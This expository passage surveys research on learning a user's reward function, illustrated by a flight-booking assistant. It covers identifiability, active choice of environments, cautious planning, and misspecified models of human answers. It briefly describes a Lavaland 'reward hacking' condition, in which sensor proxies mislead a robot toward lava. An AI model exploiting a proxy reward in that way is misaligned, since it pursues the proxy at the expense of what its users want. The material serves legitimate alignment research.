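Let flight G be a nonstop daytime flight for $7 on a propeller plane, and let q be the value the user places on flying in a propeller plane. Suppose the assistant's prior gives equal odds to q being −6, 0 or 6, whatever the other weights are. A, B and C are all jets, so answers about them leave these odds unchanged, just as training on grass and dirt provides no information about the weight on lava.

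Changed probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose C arrives late one time in five, and the user judges it by its average value, −13. A user who doesn't mind delays would value C at −13 whether or not it is late. Another user might value it at −10 on time and −25 late, which also averages −13. In winter, when C is late half the time, its average value is still −13 for the first user but falls to −17.5 for the second.

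### The transfer theorem

Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can be total. Let R₁ be the true reward. Let τ₁(s, a) and τ₂(s, a) be the probabilities of each next state s′ after action a in state s, in the training and test environments respectively. Then for any function L(s, a), some reward R₂ satisfies both of these conditions:

E_τ₁[ R₂(s, a, s′) ] = E_τ₁[ R₁(s, a, s′) ] for every s and a

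E_τ₂[ R₂(s, a, s′) ] = L(s, a) wherever τ₁(s, a) ≠ τ₂(s, a)

In training, every action has the same average reward under R₂ as under the true reward, so the two can't be distinguished using data that depend only on these averages. In the test environment, each action whose outcome probabilities have changed can have any average reward under R₂.

In the proof, the rewards for the possible next states, given one state and action, are the unknowns in two linear equations. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. For example, C is worth 100 in winter if its value is −88.3 when it is on time and 288.3 when it is late, and these values still average −13 in training.

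The theorem covers anything one can compute from the Q-values in training, including optimal policies. It also covers proxy queries if the user compares average results, because a policy's value depends on the reward only through the averages in the first equation. A user who compares complete trajectories gives more information, because they see C on time and C late as separate options, and noisy answers then reveal how much a delay matters. Even then, the rewards of outcomes that never occur in training stay unknown.

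The result requires a reward that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it cannot be redistributed between next states, and this ambiguity disappears. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction may not be justified. In the flight example, it would mean that the user cares which flight the assistant books but not whether it arrives late. A linear reward with a feature for lateness is less restrictive and leaves only the weight of a delay undetermined. Comparisons among A, B and C cannot reveal this weight if the three flights are late equally often, but a comparison with a more punctual flight would.

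### Learning from several environments

A system can deliberately change the environment, for example by adding a more punctual flight. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a learner choose a series of environments and observe an agent's optimal policy in each. They distinguish two reasons why the reward stays unknown. Representational unidentifiability is harmless because multiplying every state's reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change behaviour in any environment. Experimental unidentifiability means that two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those tried so far.

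In one example, an agent in a maze walks to square x by a route that passes through square y. It may want only x, or it may also want y a little. Moving the walls so that y is close and x is far away distinguishes the two explanations, and how far away x must be before the agent settles for y shows how the two rewards compare.

If the learner can choose any transition probabilities for d states, it can find every state's reward to within ε using a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). Rewards here run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The method has three steps:

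1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose within each pair. Repeat with the winners until the best state is left, and find the worst in the same way.
2. In each other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states.
3. Adjust the odds of each gamble after each choice, halving the range of possible rewards every time.

For 100 states and ε = 0.01, this takes about 20 experiments. The number is small because each experiment reveals the agent's choices in all states at once. The 20 experiments contain nearly 800 choices, whereas a user who answers proxy queries makes one choice at a time. The method also assumes that the agent never makes a mistake.

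In practice, a learner usually has a limited set of environments to choose from. Amin and Singh propose greedily picking the environment that would rule out the largest volume of possible rewards in the worst case. If the best strategy can guarantee ruling out a certain volume with n experiments, the greedy rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of that volume, where V is the initial volume of possible rewards.

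An approximate version of the greedy rule was tested on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random rules. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. No method that used a single maze got the error below 5.

### When someone else chooses the tasks

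Often the machine cannot choose its tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person's reward in each task is the sum of a known part, specific to the task, and an unknown part that is the same in every task. The machine proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is more than ε worse than the best policy.

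Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts on the reward at its centre. A correction shows on which side of a plane through the centre the true reward lies. The algorithm discards the other side and fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. Each mistake therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the volume, which limits the total number of mistakes to

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

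for d weights between −1 and 1 and suitably scaled features. With three weights and ε = 0.1, the machine makes at most 101 mistakes, however many tasks it faces. In the worst case, any algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

This guarantee limits mistakes but doesn't ensure that the machine learns the reward. If the same task keeps recurring, the machine soon performs it well and learns nothing that would help elsewhere. Even choosing the known part of the reward can't always fix this. If A, B and C were the only flights, an employer could offer the user bonuses for avoiding stops or red-eyes, but no such bonus would reveal where the user's weights lie along the hidden direction (1, 1, 2), because the three flights don't differ in that direction.

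### When two environments are enough

Noisy choices can identify a reward from as few as two environments, because they show how strong preferences are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Q combines the action's immediate reward with the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of randomness. If π(a|s) gives the observed choice probabilities in one environment with transition probabilities T, then for any function v of the state, the reward

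f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

explains them perfectly. An agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and one environment can't separate these motives.

A second environment, or a second discount factor, changes the value of what follows but not the immediate reward. Let T̃ and γ̃ be the transition probabilities and discount factor in the second case. Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

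w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every s and a only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The choices in both environments then determine the reward up to an added constant. With 20 states and five actions, this is a system of 100 equations in 40 unknowns, so the condition should usually hold if the environments differ enough.

Nearly identical environments can satisfy the condition and still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it also depended on the next state, each extra environment would provide only one more average of the reward over next states for each state and action, so two environments might not be enough.

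Finite data never give exact probabilities, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) aim for rewards that transfer to within an error of ε. Villin and colleagues, whose system chooses where to request demonstrations, split the loss in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available training environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

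The experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method could use ten training environments and received 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments not used for training.

| Training environments | Chosen actively | Used in turn | Only one used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about equally different | 2.9 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
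| Some similar, some very different | 12.6 | 19.6 | 24.4 |

When the environments were about equally different from one another, using several of them helped far more than actively choosing which ones to use. Active choice helped more when some environments largely repeated others. In a separate test with mazes, the active rule often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that the non-goal squares were all equally worthless.

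These experiments used small environments, linear rewards and simulated experts with a known level of randomness. They also used demonstrations, but the fixed part of the loss would affect proxy queries too. If no training environment contains a propeller plane, better questions about jets won't help the assistant value G.

### Acting on what remains uncertain

A question about E and G would help, but the assistant may have to buy before it can ask. E costs $8 and is worth −8. G is worth q − 7, with q still equally likely to be −6, 0 or 6. Three common rules give the following scores.

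| Rule | E | G | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −8 | −7 | G |
| Worst possible reward | −8 | −13 | E |
| Average minus variance | −8 | −31 | E |

Planning with the average reward ignores the uncertainty, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Doing so is reasonable if the prior is sound. But the average for q comes entirely from the prior, which no answer has tested. A default average of zero for lava reflects ignorance rather than evidence that lava is harmless, and the robot can't undo driving into it.

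The variance penalty depends on the unit of reward, because variance is in squared dollars. Here, the assistant buys E whenever the penalty multiplies the variance by more than 1/24. The chance that the user loves propeller planes also increases the penalty on G.

Worst-case planning usually works with a sample of rewards from the posterior, so the result depends on the size of the sample. If the posterior gives a 5% chance that some feature is disastrous, a sample of ten rewards will miss that possibility about 60% of the time, and a sample of 100 will miss it less than 1% of the time.

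Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward can change which reward counts as the worst, even though it doesn't change which flight is best under that reward. Flights B and F are both nonstop red-eyes, at $7 and $9. Suppose the weights are equally likely to be (−1, −5, −3) or (1, −3, 1), which give the same answers about A, B and C.

| Reference point | Worst value of B | Worst value of F | Purchase |
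|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, as the weights are written | −10 | −12 | B |
| Value of B | 0 | −2 | B |
| Value of F | −2 | 0 | F |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the assistant picks whichever option is the reference point unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward. Minimax regret avoids this arbitrariness because it compares each option with the best one under the same reward, so any added constant cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead compared several reference points in a preliminary test. The average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. With this reference point, an unsure robot behaves much as it did in training.

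They also had to decide when to take the minimum. The robot can find the single reward under which the whole trajectory does worst, or it can take the worst reward separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious, and it was much more robust in their test. They attribute this to the small sample. For each dangerous kind of terrain, the step-by-step version only needs the sample to include some reward that penalises it, rather than a single reward that penalises all of them at once.

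### Lavaland

The main experiments of inverse reward design used this kind of planning in a grid world called Lavaland. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often a robot using their method and a robot maximising the proxy reward entered a lava square.

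There were four conditions:

- **Side effects.** The robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the weight on lava had no effect in training.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers for each square, with a different distribution for each terrain. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples of the safe terrains supplied the proxy reward.
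- **Classified terrain.** The observations were the same, but a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy reward used the labels.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. With two sensors, it headed for targets that both sensors detected, because it couldn't tell from the training data which sensor to trust. It also avoided lava when it worked from raw observations. Lava squares produced unfamiliar numbers, so their value varied across the sampled rewards and was likely to be low under at least one of them.

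Classified terrain was much harder for all the methods. The classifier had to give every lava square one of the three familiar labels, and there was a fair chance that at least one square would look like a target. A familiar label removes much of the evidence that a square is unfamiliar. The same problem could affect any system that summarises the world in a few features before it reasons about reward.

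The same caution that keeps the robot out of lava would also keep it away from something good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. If the airline cut the price of G to $3, G's average value would be 5 higher than E's. But G's worst value would be −9, so an assistant that plans for the worst would still buy E. The robot in Lavaland could usually reach the target despite this caution because most maps had another route over familiar ground.

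### Asking the same question in several environments

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined cautious planning with the proxy queries of Mindermann and colleagues. The system collects the environments it meets in use into batches. For each batch, it repeats the following steps a set number of times:

1. Choose one query, a set of five proxy rewards, for its expected information gain over the whole batch.
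2. Work out what each proxy would lead to in each environment.
3. Ask the user to pick the best proxy separately for each environment.
4. Update the belief after each answer, so that the posterior from one environment is the prior for the next.

The final belief then carries over to the next batch.

The flights show why the answers need to be separate. Take the proxies (−1, 0, 0), which gives higher reward to cheap flights, and (1, 0, 0), which gives higher reward to expensive ones. If A, B and C are on offer, the first proxy selects A and the second selects C, which the user prefers. If only B and D are on offer, the first selects D and the second selects B, and the user prefers D. Separate answers also let the assistant learn the effect of price from B and D. But if the user had to pick one proxy for both lists, the total value would be −23 either way, so the choice would be arbitrary.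 Liampas tried asking for one answer per batch and found that the belief stayed uncertain.

The experiments used 12-by-12 grids and simulated answers. With a single environment, regret came close to zero after about 50 queries, but the system never fully identified the true reward. The batch versions did identify it:

| Environments per batch | Queries per batch | Queries needed | Answers needed |
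|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The number of answers measures the user's effort more fairly than the number of queries, since a single query in ten environments takes ten answers. Even by this measure, ten answers from ten environments were more useful than about 50 from one. Using more environments does require more planning, because five proxies in ten environments need 50 policies.

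Liampas also tested four cautious planners. Two used the worst of the sampled rewards at each step, one with 10 samples and the other with 100. The other two subtracted the variance, multiplied by 1 in one planner and by 100 in the other. The planner that multiplied the variance by 1 best balanced reward and certainty. Even this planner collected much less reward than an ordinary one while the reward was still uncertain, and some cautious robots stayed close to where they started. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The loss disappeared once the system had learned the reward, at about the same time the ordinary planner became optimal.

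In another test, each of six batches introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches. The system needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance. While the system was very uncertain, the cautious planner's reward had about half the variance of the ordinary planner's.

This shows that the system can learn the weight of a feature when it first appears, but not that it can recognise a feature nobody had thought of. Every reward under consideration already included a weight for each feature that would appear later. The assistant could learn about propeller planes this way only if its designer had listed them in advance. Liampas also lacked the computing power to try the 2018 work's better methods of choosing queries. A program with access to the true reward gave all the answers, so the study doesn't show whether people could reliably compare five behaviours in ten environments.

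## When the model of the user's answers is wrong

In the experiments on proxy queries described so far, a program answered the queries using the same answer model that the system used to interpret them. Real people may overlook an option, make more mistakes than expected, or judge something other than the total reward. The reward functions the system considers may also not include one that matches what they want. In all these cases, the system can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still assign very high probability to a wrong reward function.

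### Options the user never considered

Suppose the assistant learns by watching the user book flights. The website lists A and C on its first page and B on its second, and the user books C without opening the second page. If the assistant assumes the user also turned down B, it gives p = 3 a probability of 0.950 instead of 0.860. This is the same error as summing over the whole pool after a query about only A and C.

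In that case the mistake only makes the assistant too sure of something true. It does more damage if the assistant knows that p is 3 and is unsure whether the stop penalty s is 0 or 5. A and C both have one stop, so the booking gives no information about s, and the probability of s = 5 should stay at 50%. But the assistant lowers it to 6.5% because it thinks the user passed up a cheaper nonstop flight. It would then buy C even if B were available, which would leave this user 3 worse off than B would.

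Freedman and colleagues sorted mistakes about which options the user can choose from into five classes. In the A classes, the user could have chosen the best option from the real and assumed sets combined, while in the B classes only the robot's assumed set contains that option. They left out cases where the user picks something outside the assumed set, because the robot would detect the mistake.

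They tested the classes in four 20-by-20 grid worlds with a goal and varying amounts of lava. For each class and grid, they randomly drew six pairs of choice sets, with one set in each pair for a simulated person and the other for the robot. The person demonstrated the best route in their own set. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real set, so a negative number means the mistake helped.

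| Class | The robot's assumed set | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Lacks some options, adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Lacks some options, adds others | No | 2.059 |

Swapping the two sets turns an A1 case into an A2 case. The person gives the same demonstration either way, so one robot gains what the other loses. On average, robots in A1 were too confident, and those in A2 were too unsure by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if the two sets are equally likely to be in either order, but this is little help to a designer whose robot always errs in the same direction.

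In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. One simulated person had only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route along with shorter ones that crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, when the person wanted the opposite. The median regret was zero in every class, so the high average in B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

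Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick can't keep a coffee cup level. If the robot assumes the person could have demonstrated any motion, it concludes that they want to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that when people always pick the best option they have, a robot that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. Their robot therefore compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler motions, such as noisy versions of the same one.

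The two recommendations suit different users. In the grid worlds, assuming too many options did no harm on average when the person could show the best route, but did harm when they couldn't. The small differences in the table are weak evidence because there were only 24 cases per class, but the reasoning is sound. It is sensible to assume a large set of options for a capable user who knows what is available, and a small set for someone who may have been unable to show what they wanted.

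Explicit queries avoid most of this guesswork because the system wrote the list of options and can sum over exactly that list, but the user still has to look at every option. Someone who watches only the first two of five behaviours and picks the better one has in effect answered a two-option query, so the system again assumes too large a set.

### How reliably the user chooses

Mindermann and colleagues warn that β may need tuning to real data, because too low a value is inefficient and too high a value can lead to overfitting. The table shows the probability of p = 3 after one answer to the query about A and C, starting from even odds. The user's real β is 1.

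| β the assistant assumes | After the user picks C | After the user picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.598 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.018 |

A user with p = 3 picks A 27% of the time. After a single answer of A, an assistant that assumes β = 4 is 98% sure that p is 0. If it stops asking questions once the risk of buying the wrong flight is below 10%, it stops there and buys D. An assistant that assumes β = 0.25 avoids this mistake, but it switches to E only after the user has chosen C twice.

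In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved that this asymmetry is general. If the user never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the system assumes, but when the user picks a worse option, the probability of that answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Overestimating β also did more harm than underestimating it in their simulated grid worlds, so they advise erring on the low side.

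Assuming too low a β can also make the assistant overestimate a preference, which the table doesn't show. If the assistant knows the price weight and lets p take any value, the size of the preference it infers from the choice frequencies depends on the β it assumes. After unlimited answers about A and C, it would settle on p = 2.25 if it assumes β = 4, and on p = 6 if it assumes β = 0.25. Both values rank E above D, but an assistant that believes p is 6 would pay up to $6 to avoid a night flight when avoiding one is worth only $3 to the user.

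It is better to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues ask people to answer according to a known reward, so that their mistakes are visible, and then find the β that makes those answers most probable. In simulation, a β fitted to five answers for each of four known rewards worked about as well for learning new rewards as the real β. Fitting β also partly made up for some systematic biases. It helped when simulated people looked only a short way ahead, but not when they were too optimistic about their chances.

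The assumed β also affects which questions the system chooses. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when the person is reliable, and less informative when the person is unreliable. They tested fitted values of β with seven people, who gave both kinds of feedback in a grid world with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and helped especially when the system chose which kind of feedback to use. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The system could similarly fit β for the flight buyer by having them answer a few questions on behalf of an imaginary traveller with known penalties, although people may be more or less careful with someone else's preferences than with their own.

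### Differences the user doesn't notice

A single β also assumes that the user examines every question equally well. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption. For a question z, the log odds of choosing one option over the other become

η_z + β_z Δ_z

Δ_z is the difference in value that the user would find on full reflection, and β_z measures how much attention the question gets. η_z covers habits and other influences unrelated to value, such as a tendency to pick the first option. Under this model, answers may split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, or because one is much better for a reason that people rarely notice.

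Suppose the website prints prices in bold and departure times in small type, and the user overlooks A's overnight leg half the time. When they notice it, they pick C over A with probability 0.731. When they don't, A just looks $2 cheaper, and they pick C with probability 0.119. Overall they pick C 42.5% of the time, as often as an attentive user with p = 1.70 would. After unlimited answers, an assistant that allows any value of p settles on 1.70 and buys D.

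Xing proved that choice frequencies alone cannot separate reward, attention and habits. If the habits for each pair can take any value, any reward can explain any choice frequencies. Collecting more answers or using a more flexible reward model doesn't help. The system needs some restriction on attention and habits, or another kind of data.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority answer is right for every pair. Take three options worth 2, 1 and 0. The best option's advantages are hard to see, so it wins only 60% of the time against each of the others. The difference between the other two is obvious, so the middle option beats the worst 88% of the time. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting reward ranks the middle option first.

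Comparisons that form a loop can reveal some errors in the model. If one reward and one β explain all the answers, the log odds around the loop add up to zero. For an attentive flight buyer, they are 4 for B over A, −1 for A over C and −3 for C over B. For the user who misses half the overnight legs, they are 4, 0.30 and −3.67, which add up to 0.64. Distinguishing this sum from chance would take roughly a thousand answers to each pair. This test would miss a consistent habit, such as a fondness for one airline's logo, because its effects add up to zero around the loop, just as a reward's do.

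Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, loops made up 4.2% of the pattern in the log odds, against the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06). A single reward doesn't fit these votes perfectly, but the misfit is small. Inattention is only one possible cause, because pooling votes from many people and prompts can create loops even if everyone is fully attentive.

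Response times could supply some of the missing information. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, whereas their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. The task tested perception, so the results don't show how well the method works for preferences. Printing "overnight" in bold would be a simpler remedy for the flight buyer.

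### Judging the outcome or the decision

The answer model assumes that people compare the total reward of what they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people who compare short clips of behaviour judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by the regret of a clip, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available at the time:

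regret = Σ [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ]

V* is the most reward that a policy can collect on average from state s_t onwards, and Q* is the average total reward from taking action a_t there and acting optimally afterwards. In one published example, one clip shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape, and another shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the impact. The second clip has the higher total reward because its car has lost none yet, but the first has lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

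The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, as with A, B and C. They can disagree about the standby ticket, which gives the passenger A or B with equal probability. Suppose the assistant asks the user to compare a run in which the standby ticket turned out to be A with a run in which the passenger booked C. Standby is worth −12 on average and C is worth −13, so buying standby was the better decision. A user who judges decisions with β = 1 therefore prefers the first run 73% of the time, although A is worse than C. An assistant that compares totals would interpret this as a preference for A over C. After enough such answers, it would settle on p = 1 and buy D.

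If people did judge by regret, their answers would be more useful. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of all pairs of clips of a given length would then determine which policies are optimal, whether or not people make mistakes. If people judge by total reward, the same comparisons can fail to determine this. One such failure is the problem described earlier with exact rankings and random outcomes, which disappears if people make mistakes in the assumed way.

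Another failure can occur no matter what kinds of mistakes people make in their answers. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the constant. But the constant matters if the task can end early. If a robot loses 1 per step, it should reach its goal quickly, but if it gains 1 per step, it does best by never reaching the goal. Comparing complete runs of different lengths would reveal the constant.

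Knox and colleagues also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The participants first learned the rules and rewards of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid, then compared pairs of short clips. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward did, with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would score 0.69. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when it was trained on few preferences, though both models did well with many. This is decent evidence that people's preferences depend on more than total reward, but it comes from a single game without random outcomes, so it can't show how people would judge an unlucky standby ticket.

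Using regret also takes more computation, because it requires computing V* and Q* separately for each reward under consideration, which means solving a million planning problems for a million rewards. Knox and colleagues approximate these values by using whichever policy in a stored set does best under each reward. They get the policies by planning for random rewards, much as Mindermann and colleagues build a proxy pool.

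Designers can also try to get people to answer as the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this without changing what people want. Showing people each clip's total reward or regret worked well, but it requires already knowing the true reward. Training people to judge clips by one of these measures also worked. When a follow-up experiment asked people to apply their training to a new task, though, they did not follow one of the models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question is the easiest option, but it had a significant effect only for some models and settings. For the standby ticket, the assistant could at least ask either "which result would you rather have?" or "which ticket would you rather buy?", and interpret the answer accordingly.

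### When the true reward is not on the list

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest to the real distribution of the data, even when none of the candidates is right. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's real probability to its predicted probability. For reward queries, the closest candidate is the reward that best predicts the answers to the questions the system actually asked, which may not be the reward that leads to the best decisions.

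Suppose the assistant considers only p = 0 and p = 3 and keeps asking about A and C, with β = 1. The posterior ends up at p = 3 if the user's real penalty is above 1.58, and at p = 0 if it is below. A user with p = 1.8 should get D, since E costs $2 more. But as this user answers more questions, the assistant eventually becomes more and more certain that it should buy E. Mindermann and colleagues' system was similarly confident and wrong when it assumed that a quadratic reward was linear.

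At a penalty of 1.58 the two candidates are equally wrong, but the assistant still tends to become sure of one of them, because its log odds wander at random and drift further from zero over time. After 100 answers, there is about a three-in-four chance that it is more than 99% sure of one candidate. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect with two equally bad statistical models.

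A wrong model can also make the stated uncertainty meaningless even when the estimate is right. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time may contain it at almost any other rate. The learning rate in the title is the power to which the system raises the probability of each observation. A power below 1 makes each observation count for less. With a power of 0.1, the undecided assistant would almost never be 99% sure after 100 answers. But if the true reward is on the list after all, the assistant would need about ten times as many answers to learn it.

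*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that instead tries to detect the problem by estimating β together with the reward. If the true reward is on the list, it should explain the person's behaviour with a fairly high β. If the behaviour looks almost random under every reward, the list is probably missing something, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input. For this test, all the weight vectors need the same length, because larger weights have the same effect as a higher β.

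In one example, a robot arm considered only efficiency and a cup's distances from a table and a laptop. A simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, a distance the robot did not consider. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the rewards and concentrated on the lowest values of β. When a real person imperfectly demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right reward with a moderately high β.

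This check would miss the flight buyer who minds stops only on overnight flights. That user values A, B and C at −11, −7 and −8. The linear weights (−1, −5, −5) give the same differences between the three flights, so the answers look as reliable as those of any other user with β = 1. A question about C and E would expose the problem, because both are daytime flights for $8 and only C has a stop. The linear reward predicts that the user picks E more than 99% of the time, but this user picks each flight half the time. No linear reward under which people dislike paying fits both this and the earlier answers.

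A longer list of rewards makes such failures harder to detect, because almost any single answer can be explained by some reward on the list. Bobu and colleagues expect that a system would need much more, and more varied, input before no reward could explain all of it. The flight assistant can't get that variety because its pool contains only A, B and C, so the assistant can't ask about C and E.
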